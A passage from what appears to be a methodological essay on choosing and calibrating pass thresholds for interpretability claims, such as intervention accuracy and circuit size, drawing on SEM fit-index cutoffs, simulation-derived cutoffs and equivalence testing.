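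Fixing a cutoff also forces researchers to decide what they will do if they miss it. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) set the wording of each possible conclusion in advance and never lowered a threshold. Its first three tests all failed, and each failure determined the design of the next stage. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) skipped an experiment priced at about $205 because a preliminary check gave no usable result in any of six conditions. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) ended one stage without running that stage's causal test because the network had not met a strict behavioral standard.

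A fixed cutoff also helps reviewers, because "above 0.90 on these swaps" is much easier to check than "high". *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) publicly lists every registered prediction and marks each as passed, failed or impossible to score. Its dated records let readers verify that each threshold was set before the data came in.

Preregistration stops researchers from changing the standard after the test, but they can still choose a favorable test beforehand. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) acknowledges that all its sealed results depend on choices made earlier with development data. One alternative the researchers set aside had ranked the two interventions in the opposite order. The paper discloses this, so readers can take it into account, but they could not have learned it from any pass mark.

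### Why one value for the whole field is harder to justify

None of these benefits requires different studies to use the same cutoff. Agarwal and colleagues could hold themselves to their own cutoffs, and a reviewer can check any cutoff that has a date and a definition.

Comparability does seem to call for a common cutoff. If one paper requires 80 percent accuracy and another 99, their claims to have found a circuit don't mean the same thing. But a common cutoff makes studies comparable only if the rest of the test is also the same, including the mix of swaps and the baseline.

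Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much a shared threshold helps by analyzing one GPT-2 task in thousands of ways. The analyses varied seven choices, including the evaluation measure, the method of removing components and the threshold for accepting a circuit, with all options taken from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale summarized each circuit in a standard statement of which layers perform the task and how many components take part. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73.2 percent of the time. The most common statement attributed the task to the early layers, and the second most common attributed it to the late ones.

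Using the same threshold throughout reduced the disagreement only to 70.7 percent, and using the same evaluation measure reduced it only to 59.4 percent. The threshold was also much stricter for some measures than for others. It rejected every candidate circuit in 0.3 percent of analyses with one measure and in 78 percent with another. Mahale tested only one model and one task, and studied circuits instead of interchange interventions, but the results are strong evidence that agreeing on a threshold alone does little to make studies comparable.

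A better argument for a shared cutoff is that researchers who set their own can set it too low. Newsom credits shared cutoffs in SEM with raising the standard for good fit. But a shared cutoff can also be easy to pass if researchers can choose which swaps to test. Asking researchers to justify their cutoff against the score a false claim would get addresses both problems.

A common cutoff makes most sense for a benchmark, where everyone uses the same networks, tasks, swaps and measure. But that cutoff would apply only to that benchmark.

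### How the bar shapes the finding

A bar can also determine what a study finds. He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks, each with six internal units, to track whether the number of ones in a binary sequence is odd or even. All 30 reached 100 percent accuracy. They then measured circuit size, the number of units in the smallest sufficient set. With a bar of 0.90, the circuit had two units in 10 networks, three units in 19 networks and four units in one network.

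They did the same for GPT-2 and five language models with the same design, on the task of naming the right one of two people. The five differ from one another only in the random seed used for training. Here the components are attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. The table gives the best intervention accuracy for two and three heads, and the circuit size that follows from each bar:

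| Model | Best two heads | Best three heads | Size at 0.90 | Size at 0.95 | Size at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.466 | 0.905 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 0.963 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 49 | 0.907 | 0.992 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 343 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The five seed models all need two heads at a cutoff of 0.90 and three at 0.98, so at either cutoff a researcher might conclude that training reliably produces circuits of the same size. The models look different only at a cutoff in between. Even raising the cutoff from 0.90 to 0.91 would add a head to three of the six circuits, without any change to the models.

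The same thing can happen as a model trains. In one of the language models, the circuit size at a cutoff of 0.95 went from two heads to three and back to two during the second half of training, while accuracy on the task stayed above 97 percent. The size changed because the score of the best pair of heads fell below the cutoff and then rose back above it, but someone who saw only the sizes might think the model had reorganized itself twice. He and colleagues also found that the closer a score is to the cutoff, the more trials it takes to establish which side it is on.

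In Elimadi's study, the bar even decides which of two models has the smaller circuit. Elimadi took one copy of GPT-2 and continued its training in the ordinary way. A second copy received adversarial training, in which an attack alters the model's inputs to make its predictions worse. These are the numbers of connections each circuit needed to recover a given share of the model's performance:

| Training | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
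|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Adversarial | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

A study with a bar of 70 percent would have found that adversarial training makes the circuit about twice as large, while one with a bar of 95 percent would have found that it makes the circuit eight times smaller. Elimadi reports all five values, so readers can see the reversal. He and colleagues similarly registered claims at seven bars, from 0.50 to 0.98, when they tested larger language models. Reporting several bars takes little extra work and would be a good habit whenever the finding is a circuit's size.

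### Intervention accuracy and fit indices compared

Intervention accuracy shares some of the faults that made fixed cutoffs misleading in SEM. Like SEM fit scores, it depends on the design of the study as well as on how wrong the model is. Fit scores vary with things like the quality of the questionnaire, and intervention accuracy varies with things like the mix of swaps. But psychologists can't easily change a questionnaire after collecting data, while interpretability researchers can rerun the same network with several mixes of swaps and report all the results.

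The temptation to search is probably worse in interpretability. RMSEA at least penalizes each estimate that a researcher adds to an SEM, but intervention accuracy has no penalty for a more flexible alignment. Researchers can also easily try many layers and measures. But they can usually generate as many new inputs as they need for a final test. Eftekharizadeh fixed every decision rule in advance and analyzed each set of test questions only once, because a series of methods that ends at the first success "is a search".

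Sampling error is a much smaller problem for intervention accuracy than for SEM, because researchers can rerun a network at will, while recruiting thousands more people for a study is expensive. With 10,000 independent swaps, an accuracy of 0.90 has a standard error of only 0.3 percentage points. He and colleagues tested all 16,384 combinations of 14 attention heads on 2,048 pairs of sentences for each of their six models. With that much data, researchers can be confident that a shortfall in accuracy is real, but they still have to decide whether it matters.

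Finally, interpretability researchers can work with real networks whose algorithms they know. SEM researchers can simulate data from a model they chose, as Hu and Bentler did, but they can't find a human population whose true model is known. A neural network is a program, so researchers can build one that runs a particular algorithm, or damage one in a known way, as McCann did. They can see how right and wrong algorithms score under the planned test before they choose a cutoff. Networks built this way may be tidier than those trained on ordinary text, so a cutoff that works for them may be wrong for a large language model.

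## Deriving a cutoff for one study by simulation

An RMSEA of 0.05 can indicate good fit for one questionnaire and mean almost nothing for another. Some methodologists have therefore proposed keeping the fit indices but calculating a new cutoff for each study. *The simulation-cum-ROC approach* reviews four ways to produce these "tailored cutoffs". A simulation that matches the real study's model and sample size shows what scores a correct model and a wrong one would get in that study. The same idea works for intervention accuracy, because researchers can build networks whose algorithm they know.

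### Planting an error of known size

The best-known tailored cutoffs are dynamic fit index cutoffs. *Evaluating Model Fit of Measurement Models in Confirmatory Factor Analysis* describes the basic method as a generalization of Hu and Bentler's simulations. McNeish and Wolf (2024) extended the cutoffs to a wider range of models in *Direct Discrepancy Dynamic Fit Index Cutoffs for Arbitrary Covariance Structure Models*.

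The researcher first fits the model to the real data and treats the resulting estimates as the truth. They then simulate hundreds of samples from these estimates, each as large as the real one, and refit the model to every sample. This gives the range of scores that a correct model would get. Next, the researcher adds something to the simulated truth that the model leaves out, such as a loading of a stated size, and fits the unchanged model to new samples. This gives the range of scores for a model with that error. The cutoff is a value that separates the two ranges, for example one that rejects at most 5 percent of the correct models and at least 95 percent of the wrong ones.

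We can try this on the questionnaire from the previous sections that measures two traits with five items each. The model assumes that the traits are unrelated, and the planted error is a correlation of 0.50 between them. For RMSEA and normally distributed data, we can calculate both ranges approximately from the χ² distribution instead of simulating them:

| Loadings | Cases | 95% of correct models score below | 95% of wrong models score above |
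|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 500 | 0.029 | 0.066 |
| 0.8 | 1,000 | 0.021 | 0.071 |
| 0.4 | 500 | 0.029 | 0.023 |
| 0.4 | 1,000 | 0.021 | 0.031 |

With 500 people, any cutoff between 0.029 and 0.066 meets both targets if the items are good, but no cutoff does if they are poor, because the two ranges overlap. In the second case, the researcher learns that the study cannot reliably detect the error and needs more people or better items. A researcher who simply used Hu and Bentler's cutoff of 0.06 would not learn this. With 500 people, that cutoff would catch about 99 percent of the wrong models if the items are good and about 2 percent if they are poor.

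McNeish and Wolf report that tailored cutoffs have performed well in simulations. But they note that earlier methods worked only for certain models or response scales, and that the cutoffs did not always have a standard interpretation.

The four approaches also give researchers no way to decide which index to trust when several disagree. *The simulation-cum-ROC approach* tries every cutoff for each index and compares how many wrong and how many correct models each one rejects. Researchers then give the most weight in the real study to the index that best separated wrong models from correct ones in the simulation. This would have helped in the preregistered study of language models that passed on RMSEA and failed on CFI.

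### Cutoffs from correct models alone

In *Flexible cutoff values for fit indices*, Niemand and Mai (2018) simulated only correct models. The researcher chooses α, the share of correct models to reject, between 0.001 and 0.1, and the simulated scores then determine the cutoff. They found that features such as sample size and the number of items biased many indices, and that flexible cutoffs compensated for this. The advantage over fixed cutoffs was greatest for moderate errors. They also tested the method on data that were not normally distributed.

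This method works without anyone having to invent an error, but it doesn't control how many wrong models pass. In the two-trait example, the flexible RMSEA cutoff for α = 0.05 is 0.029 with 500 people, whether the items are good or poor. That cutoff would reject nearly every wrong model with good items and about 88 percent with poor ones. With 200 people, the cutoff rises to 0.046 and would reject only about 38 percent of the wrong models with poor items. Raising α would reject more of them, but a researcher who hadn't simulated any wrong models wouldn't know that this was necessary.

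For RMSEA and normal data, a flexible cutoff rejects exactly the same samples as the χ² test of exact fit. The cutoff gets stricter as the sample grows, reaching about 0.005 with 20,000 people, so, like that test, it would reject models for trivial errors once the sample is large enough. A dynamic cutoff can avoid this if the researcher picks a value near the wrong models' scores, because models with errors much smaller than the planted one will then usually pass. Niemand and Mai describe their values as orientation points that should not be the only basis for accepting or rejecting a model, and say that a flexible cutoff cannot make up for a poor index.

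### Correcting the score instead of the cutoff

Another way to deal with sample size is to remove its effect from the index. In October 2026, Song and Hong proposed a correction based on the bootstrap, a method that draws new samples from the data already collected. They first adjust the data so that the correlations match the model's exactly. Then they draw new samples from the adjusted data and refit the model to each. Because the model fits the adjusted data perfectly, any misfit in the new samples must come from sampling error. They subtract the average of this misfit from the misfit in the real data, and correct the baseline model's misfit in the same way.

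Song and Hong tested two relatives of CFI in 18 simulated conditions with 200 to 1,000 cases. The correction reduced the indices' typical error by 62 to 87 percent and did better than an ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the data without adjusting them first. It was weaker in samples of 100 with many extreme values, where it removed an average of 63 to 72 percent of the sampling error in correct models. An existing formula for one of the two indices removed at least 91 percent.

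A more accurate score still needs a cutoff. Song and Hong fitted a three-factor model to nine ability tests taken by 301 students. Its ordinary CFI was 0.931. The version of CFI based on residual correlations works out to about 0.948 before correction and was 0.959 after it. The correction would therefore move the model above the familiar cutoff of 0.95, but that cutoff was set for a different index. The only cutoff Song and Hong mention for the residual-based version is a tentative 0.99 from its inventor, which the model would not meet.

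### Who decides what error to plant

One objection to dynamic cutoffs is that the researcher still chooses which error to plant, and the cutoff depends heavily on that choice. In the example with good items and 500 people, the highest cutoff that rejects 95 percent of the wrong models is about 0.03 if the planted correlation is 0.30, 0.066 if it is 0.50, and 0.13 if it is 0.80. A researcher who wants a model to pass can plant a very large error, show that the cutoff detects it, and accept anything smaller.

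Defenders of the method can reply that every cutoff depends on some choice of error. Hu and Bentler chose the errors behind their 0.95 cutoff, but few people who use it think about what those errors were. With a dynamic cutoff, the choice appears in the study, so a reader who considers a correlation of 0.30 serious can object to a cutoff based on 0.50 and calculate another. Researchers can also report cutoffs for several sizes of error.

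The reply works only if the researcher explains why the planted error is the smallest that would matter. *The simulation-cum-ROC approach* likewise defines a misspecified model as one that is wrong "to an intolerable degree", and no simulation can determine what is intolerable. The researcher should also plant each type of error that would change the study's conclusion, because a cutoff that detects a missing correlation may not detect a missing loading.

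### Planting algorithms in networks

To derive a cutoff for intervention accuracy, researchers need networks that implement the proposed algorithm and near misses that implement a slightly different one. They can train these networks with swaps, as Geiger and colleagues did for the conjunction network, or use a compiler such as Tracr, which turns a short program directly into a transformer's weights. The best near misses give the same answers as the proposed algorithm on ordinary inputs, because a network with different answers is easy to rule out without swaps.

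The researcher then runs the same test on all of these networks, with the same type of alignment, search, mix of swaps and amount of training data as in the real study. The researcher needs to repeat the alignment search for each near miss, because the cutoff has to account for how good a search can make a false claim look.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The proposed algorithm adds the digits x and y and then adds z. A researcher trains 40 networks that do this and 40 that add y and z first. Another 40 store x + y in the expected location only if it is below 17 and handle larger sums elsewhere. All 120 networks answer every ordinary input correctly. The researcher searches each one for x + y and counts how many reach each intervention accuracy:

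| Cutoff | Correct networks that pass | Networks adding y + z first that pass | Networks handling large sums elsewhere that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| 0.90 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| 0.93 | 38 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 9 of 40 |
| 0.96 | 27 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |

A cutoff of 0.93 rejects 5 percent of the correct networks and accepts 5 percent of those that add y and z first. If the network under study scores 0.91, it fails, though it would pass the cutoff of 0.90 that some papers use. A score of 0.94 would be good evidence against the network adding y and z first, but not against it handling large sums elsewhere, because no cutoff in the table separates that kind of network well from the correct ones.

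This happens because only 3 of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 17 or more, so about 94 percent of random swaps involve no large sum. The researcher could solve this by scoring the swaps with large sums separately. The correct networks would still do well on them, while the near misses would usually fail.

Forty networks of each kind is also a small sample. If 2 of 40 near misses pass, the true pass rate could be from about 1 to 17 percent. Training hundreds of small networks takes little compute, so a researcher who wants to claim a 5 percent error rate should usually train more.

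### Ten systems with known explanations

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (July 2026), Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues carried out a much broader calibration, using ten simulated systems for which the right high-level explanation is known. One is a transformer that Tracr compiled from a program that ranks the items in a sequence. The others include logic circuits, a gene network, a predator-prey population, a gas and the MOS 6502 processor. For each system, they wrote down the valid explanation and made invalid versions, for example by reversing a rule or adding noise. They then tested which of more than thirty measures, including IIA, could tell valid explanations from invalid ones.

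The study rescaled every measure so that 0 means no error and 1 means the maximum error. A good measure should assign an error of at most 0.10 to a valid explanation and at least 0.15 to an invalid one. Measures based on causal abstraction best separated valid explanations from invalid ones, while many others assigned high errors even to valid explanations.

If we take the share of failed swaps as the error, 0.10 corresponds to an intervention accuracy of 90 percent and 0.15 to 85 percent. These values should not become new fixed cutoffs, because Méloux and colleagues chose them after looking at the scores on this benchmark and used them to compare measures, not to judge a particular network. They also planted the flaws in the invalid explanations, and some of those flaws were large. An explanation with a subtler flaw could score well below 0.15.

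### Six errors that are hard to see

Méloux and colleagues also built six small experiments in which the error is invisible in ordinary behavior or appears only under particular interventions. They ran each measure 100 times on the valid and invalid versions and counted the error as detected if the scores differed significantly. The table compares IIA with their own measure, the causal abstraction error (CAE):

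| Error in the explanation | IIA | CAE without disturbing unmapped parts | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Omits a resource that affects the final number of prey | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| 2. Omits a hidden backup route to the output | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| 3. Gets an intermediate value wrong and compensates later | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| 4. Says an intermediate variable affects the output when it doesn't | Detected | Detected | Detected |
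| 5. Is wrong about an intermediate value that no input produces | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| 6. Says an intermediate variable doesn't affect the output when it does | Missed | Detected | Detected |

The third experiment shows why IIA can miss an error completely. The system doubles its input and adds 3. In the false explanation, the system triples the input, takes two thirds of the result and adds 3. If the source input is 4, a swap puts 8 into the system and 12 into the explanation, and both output 11. IIA compares only the outputs, so this explanation would score 100 percent however many swaps the researcher ran.

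Two of the other results are surprising. In the sixth experiment, IIA missed an error that a standard interchange intervention should reveal, because swapping the intermediate variable changes the system's output but not the explanation's. The test may never have swapped a variable that the explanation treats as irrelevant. In the fifth, IIA detected an error that a standard swap should not reveal, because such a swap copies only values that some input produces. The test may have drawn its source states more widely. Small choices in how to run IIA can evidently determine which errors it catches, so researchers have good reason to calibrate the exact version they plan to use.

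### The causal abstraction error

CAE averages the discrepancy between the explanation and the system over many interventions:

CAE = average of D[ Alg(ν), τ(Net(μ)) ]

Here ν is an intervention on the algorithm and μ is the matching intervention on the network. The function τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. D measures how far those values are from the algorithm's own, so a perfect explanation scores 0.

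Unlike IIA, CAE can compare intermediate variables as well as outputs. It can also change several variables at once and set them to values that no input produces. The full version sometimes adds noise to the unmapped parts of the system, which the explanation treats as irrelevant. If they really are irrelevant, this should change nothing.

This last step exposed the errors in the first two experiments. In the second, the system's output is true if an intermediate variable is true or if exactly one of two supposedly irrelevant parts is on. Those parts normally stay off, so swapping the intermediate variable always gives the expected result. Only a test that turns on just one of them can reveal this second way to make the output true.

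In the gas simulation, CAE also tracked the size of the error. In a thin gas, the ideal gas law, which ignores forces between particles, had an error of about 0.02, and the van der Waals equation, which corrects for them, had an error of about 0.01. As the gas became denser, the ideal gas law got worse first, and at high densities both errors approached 1.

CAE is harder to use than IIA because the researcher must specify τ in full, including which activations correspond to each value of each variable. Most of the ten systems had no unmapped parts, so the evidence for disturbing unmapped parts comes mainly from the small experiments. In a large language model, almost everything is unmapped and much of it is needed to produce any sensible output, so filling it all with noise would probably make a correct explanation fail. Replacing a few parts at a time with their values from other inputs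 seems more reasonable, though Méloux and colleagues did not test this. They also acknowledge that CAE does not prevent researchers from making an alignment complicated enough to pass.

### What rare errors cost to find

For most of the systems, Méloux and colleagues needed only about 30 interventions to detect an invalid explanation. To test rarer errors, they compiled ranking programs for sequences of 2 to 15 items. The false explanation gave the first item the highest rank instead of the lowest whenever that item was the smallest in the sequence. In a sequence of 10 items, that happens a tenth of the time. They needed about 2.5 interventions per item in the sequence for a 95 percent chance of detection.

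An error that affects a fraction p of inputs generally takes roughly 3/p interventions to detect with 95 percent probability, regardless of the size of the network. An error on 1 percent of inputs takes about 300 random swaps, and one on 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. With 30 swaps, a researcher would have only a 26 percent chance of seeing the 1 percent error.

These figures hold only if the correct explanation never fails, as in a compiled network. In a trained network, even the correct explanation usually fails on some swaps. If the correct algorithm would score 97 percent and a slightly wrong one 96 percent, a single failure does not rule out either one, and the researcher needs about 3,600 swaps to tell them apart with a 5 percent error rate on each side. When the researcher already knows on which inputs the two algorithms disagree, testing those inputs directly takes far fewer swaps.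 Random swaps are mainly useful for finding errors that nobody has thought of.

### When planted networks differ from trained ones

The main weakness of this kind of calibration is that the planted networks may not resemble the network under study. Tracr gives each variable its own place in the network, so an alignment search can find the variables easily and a correct algorithm scores close to 100 percent. A cutoff based on those scores could reject a correct explanation of a trained network that stores the same variable less neatly. Networks trained with swaps have a similar problem, because that training directly raises the score the researcher wants to calibrate.

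The near misses can bias the cutoff in the opposite direction, making it too low. A large language model has many more directions than a small planted network, so an alignment search has more chances to combine unrelated directions into a false match. A near miss that reaches 0.85 in a small network might reach 0.95 in a large one.

Researchers can reduce both problems by giving the planted networks the same design and ordinary training as the real one, and by planting the algorithm in a copy of the real network where possible. Even then, calibration is better at ruling out a cutoff than at proving one sufficient. If near misses often reach 0.93 under the planned test, a score of 0.93 is weak evidence for the algorithm. If none of them do, near misses that the researcher didn't build could still reach it.

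## Testing that misfit is smaller than a stated margin

Suppose a researcher runs 20 interventions on a network, and its output matches the proposed algorithm's prediction every time. This result is not enough to conclude that the network implements the algorithm, because a network with a true intervention accuracy of 95 percent would still match all 20 predictions about 36 percent of the time. At 90 percent accuracy, the chance is about 12 percent, and at 86 percent it is about 5 percent. The one-sided 95 percent lower confidence bound on accuracy is therefore about 86 percent, and these 20 trials cannot rule out any accuracy above that.

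The χ² test of exact fit has the same weakness. Beribisky (2023), in *Evaluating the Performance of Existing and Novel Equivalence Tests*, simulated a structural equation model (SEM) whose misfit was too large to ignore. With samples of 50 people, the test failed to detect this misfit almost half the time. To support a claim of good fit, researchers need a test that is harder to pass when they have less data.

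### Reversing the null hypothesis

In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the misfit is at least as large as a stated margin. Researchers need enough evidence to reject this hypothesis before they can claim good fit, so a small or noisy study makes the claim harder to support rather than easier.

The method became popular in drug research. A company that makes a generic drug wants to show that the drug works like the original. Finding no statistically significant difference would prove little, since a small enough trial will almost always give that result. Regulators usually require the 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two drugs' average levels in the blood to lie between 80 and 125 percent.

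Peugh and Feldon (2020), in *How Well Does Your Structural Equation Model Fit Your Data?*, explain this kind of test with an example comparing two teaching methods, A and B. They take 0.20 standard deviations as the smallest meaningful difference in test scores. The researcher runs two one-sided tests, a procedure Schuirmann described in 1987. One tests the hypothesis that A is better than B by at least 0.20, and the other tests the hypothesis that B is better than A by at least 0.20. If both hypotheses are rejected, the researcher can conclude that the methods differ by less than 0.20.

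Researchers can get the same answer from a confidence interval. If each test has a 5 percent error rate, they reject both hypotheses exactly when the whole 90 percent interval lies between −0.20 and 0.20. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because it leaves 5 percent in each tail. The overall error rate is still at most 5 percent, because the true difference can't be both above 0.20 and below −0.20.

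Suppose a study observes a difference of 0.05. These are the approximate results for three sample sizes:

| People per group | 90% confidence interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.18 to 0.28 | No significant difference | Equivalence not shown |
| 500 | −0.05 to 0.15 | No significant difference | Equivalent |
| 5,000 | 0.02 to 0.08 | Significant difference | Equivalent |

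The ordinary test gives the same result in the first two rows, but only the larger study can rule out a meaningful difference. In the last row, the two methods differ, but by too little to matter.

### Why intervention accuracy needs only one side

An intervention accuracy can't be higher than 100 percent, so the researcher only has to show that it isn't too low. With a margin of 10 percentage points, the null hypothesis is that the true accuracy is 90 percent or less. Drug researchers call this one-sided test a non-inferiority test and use it to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an established one. The 20 matches in 20 don't pass because their lower bound is 86 percent, which is below 90 percent. With no mismatches, 29 trials would be enough to pass.

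Tests using the common SEM fit indices also need only one bound. RMSEA measures poor fit, so only its upper bound matters, and CFI measures good fit, so only its lower bound matters. A researcher who claims that two algorithms fit a network equally well needs to bound the difference in fit on both sides, because either algorithm could fit better.

Failing an equivalence test does not show that the algorithm is wrong. If the confidence interval includes accuracies on both sides of the 90 percent limit, the result is inconclusive. The researcher can conclude that the misfit is too large only if the whole interval lies below the limit.

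### The smallest margin a model can pass

Yuan, Chan and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing Structural Equation Models by Equivalence Testing With Adjusted Fit Indexes*, proposed replacing the test of exact fit in SEM with an equivalence test. Its null hypothesis is

H₀: F > ε₀

where F is the model's misfit in the whole population and ε₀ is the margin. The researcher rejects H₀, and so accepts the model, if χ² ≤ c(ε₀). The critical value c(ε₀) is the value that χ² would fall below only 5 percent of the time if the misfit were exactly ε₀. It comes from the noncentral χ² distribution, which describes the test statistic of a model with some misfit. Its average is df + (N − 1)ε₀, where df is the model's degrees of freedom and N the number of cases. Since few people have a feel for values of F, the researcher can state the margin as an RMSEA and convert it with ε₀ = df · RMSEA₀².

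Yuan and colleagues also introduced the minimum tolerable size of misspecification, or T-size. This is the smallest margin with which the model would pass, and we find it by solving

χ² = c(εₜ)

for εₜ. Yuan (2018), in *Equivalence Testing and Its Applications*, works through an example with nine cognitive tests taken by 145 students. The model has a χ² of 28.098 with 23 degrees of freedom, so the test of exact fit doesn't reject it (p = 0.212), and its RMSEA is 0.039.

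Solving for (N − 1)εₜ gives 22.705. With that much misfit, χ² would average 23 + 22.7 = 45.7, and only 5 percent of samples would give a value of 28.1 or lower. Dividing 22.705 by 144 gives an εₜ of 0.158, so the T-size RMSEA is √(0.158 / 23), or about 0.083. The researcher can therefore be 95 percent confident that the population RMSEA is at most 0.083, but not that it is below 0.05, or even 0.08.

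The three-factor model from the earlier sections, with a χ² of 130, shows the opposite pattern. Solving the same equation for that model gives a T-size RMSEA of about 0.042:

| Model | Cases | Test of exact fit | RMSEA | T-size RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine cognitive tests | 145 | Does not reject | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Three factors | 500 | Rejects | 0.031 | 0.042 |

With a margin of 0.05, the three-factor model passes the equivalence test, although it failed the test of exact fit. It is probably not exactly right, but there is good evidence that its misfit is small. The model for the cognitive tests was not rejected by the test of exact fit, but it does not pass the equivalence test. There is too little data to tell whether its misfit is small.

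CFI is harder to treat this way because it compares the model's misfit with a baseline's, and both are uncertain. Yuan takes the worst plausible case, dividing the model's largest plausible misfit by the baseline's smallest. For the cognitive tests, this gives a T-size CFI of 0.931, compared with an ordinary CFI of 0.989.

MacCallum, Browne and Sugawara described the RMSEA version in 1996, before it had its current name. They called it a test of "not-close fit", and its null hypothesis is that the RMSEA is at least 0.05. A model passes if the upper end of the 90 percent confidence interval for its RMSEA is below 0.05. As Yuan points out, the T-size RMSEA equals that upper end, so researchers whose software prints the interval already have it.

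A T-size differs from a margin because researchers specify the margin beforehand, while the T-size depends on the data, as Jiang, Mai and Yuan (2017) note in *Advances in Measurement Invariance and Mean Comparison of Latent Variables*. Reporting the T-size is useful because readers can compare it with their own margins. But a researcher who sees a T-size of 0.083 and only then decides that 0.083 is tolerable hasn't tested anything. For the 20 matches in 20, the equivalent of the T-size is 14 percentage points.

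### Adjusted cutoffs that cancel the test

By the usual cutoffs, the model of the cognitive tests has a close fit based on its ordinary RMSEA of 0.039, but only a mediocre fit based on its T-size of 0.083. Jiang and colleagues consider these cutoffs too strict for T-sizes, and Yuan and colleagues calculated looser ones.

To adjust the cutoff of 0.05, they took models whose ordinary RMSEA was exactly 0.05 and calculated the T-size RMSEA each would have. They did this for 2,400 combinations of sample size and degrees of freedom, then fitted a formula to the results. For the cognitive tests, the cutoff for close fit rises from 0.05 to 0.091, so the T-size RMSEA of 0.083 now counts as close. The CFI cutoff falls from 0.95 to 0.874, so the T-size CFI of 0.931 also meets it.

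For RMSEA, this adjustment makes the equivalence test almost the same as checking whether the ordinary RMSEA is below 0.05, the old cutoff for close fit. With a given sample size and number of degrees of freedom, a model's T-size increases with its ordinary RMSEA. The T-size is therefore below the adjusted cutoff whenever the ordinary RMSEA is below 0.05, apart from small errors in the formula. In large samples, a model whose true RMSEA is exactly 0.05 will pass roughly half the time, when an equivalence test should pass it only 5 percent of the time.

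Yuan says that the adjusted cutoffs only make it easier to communicate how good a model is, and that any set of cutoffs is arbitrary. The T-size is a valid upper bound whatever label a researcher gives it.

### What the simulations found

Beribisky compared ten equivalence tests for RMSEA and CFI with the plain cutoffs and the test of exact fit. The study used three models common in social science, with samples of 50 to 5,000 cases and 1,000 simulated samples for each condition. The margins were an RMSEA of 0.05 and a CFI of 0.95. Some fitted models were correct, some had a misfit smaller than the margin, and others had a misfit at or beyond it.

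With these margins, the RMSEA tests accepted models with misfit exactly at the margin 4 to 7 percent of the time, close to the intended 5 percent, and almost never accepted models with larger misfit. With the adjusted cutoffs, they accepted 18 to 47 percent of models at the margin, even with 5,000 cases. The adjusted CFI tests did worse in small samples. In 86.5 percent of samples of 75 cases and 58.4 percent of samples of 1,000, one of them accepted a model whose misfit exceeded the margin. As expected, the adjusted RMSEA test that calculates its interval by formula gave nearly the same results as the plain cutoff.

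The drawback of this reliability is that good models often fail in small samples. With 100 cases, the RMSEA test with a margin of 0.05 accepted one of the correct models only 18.6 percent of the time. For three models with a small misfit within the margin, the test needed about 1,000 cases to accept two of them at least 90 percent of the time, and up to 5,000 to accept the third that often. The CFI tests accepted nearly all such models with only 400 cases. Beribisky recommends using the unadjusted tests to supplement the fit indices, not replace them.

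In *Evaluating Equivalence Testing Methods for Measurement Invariance*, Counsell reached a similar conclusion about testing whether a questionnaire works the same way in different groups. The unadjusted equivalence test was the only procedure that kept its error rate below the stated level, and Counsell does not recommend the adjusted version. The unadjusted test needed larger samples or a margin wider than 0.05 to accept good models often enough.

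Peugh, Litson and Feldon (2023), in *Equivalence Testing to Judge Model Fit*, are more critical of equivalence testing. They simulated correct and misspecified models of three types, with few or many variables, 100 to 1,000 cases, normal or skewed data, and 0, 10 or 25 percent of values missing. The method performed "rather inconsistently and unreliably", especially with mildly misspecified models, and its results often depended on complex interactions among these conditions.

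Peugh and Feldon were cautiously optimistic about the method in 2020, but withdrew their support in a later letter, *The Answer is "No"*. They write that the T-size indices reject too many well-fitting models and accept too many poor ones. The indices also did not outperform the test of exact fit in common situations, such as samples of 300 or fewer, missing data and skewed data. They consider dynamic cutoffs more promising but warn against adopting them before further testing. McNeish (2023), in *Generalizability of Dynamic Fit Index, Equivalence Testing, and Hu & Bentler Cutoffs*, found that equivalence testing and dynamic cutoffs both improved on the fixed cutoffs, and that dynamic cutoffs seemed the least distorted by features of the model such as the number of items.

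Supporters of equivalence testing replied in *A Note on Comparing Equivalence Testing with Conventional Criteria* (2025). After reviewing the published results, they argued that the negative verdicts came mostly from critics misunderstanding and misapplying the method.

At least some of the criticism of the equivalence test is misplaced. The test is supposed to reject a good model when there is too little data to confirm that it is good, so frequent rejections in small samples do not show that it is faulty. Peugh and Feldon also call rejecting a well-fitting model a Type I error, but in Yuan's test a Type I error is accepting a model whose misfit exceeds the margin, and that is the only error the test is meant to limit to 5 percent. The trouble with mild misspecification may have a similar explanation, since a mildly misspecified model can have a misfit within the margin, and accepting it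 is then correct.

Misapplication is a less convincing explanation for the other problems. Beribisky and Counsell favor equivalence testing, but both found that the adjusted cutoffs accept too many poor models. Peugh and Feldon had told readers in 2020 to use those cutoffs, so the cutoffs may account for some of the poor models accepted in the later simulations. The results on skewed and missing data are also a concern, because the critical value depends on χ² following a particular distribution. Beribisky simulated only normal data. For SEM, the evidence supports using the unadjusted test with large samples of roughly normal data, and caution elsewhere.

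Each trial of intervention accuracy is either a match or a failure, so skewed data are not a problem. If the trials are independent, the researcher can calculate the lower bound exactly.

### When the margin comes from an old cutoff

An equivalence test accounts for sampling error, but it can't make a bad margin meaningful. If researchers use 0.05 from the old conventions as their margin, they keep most of the problems with those conventions.

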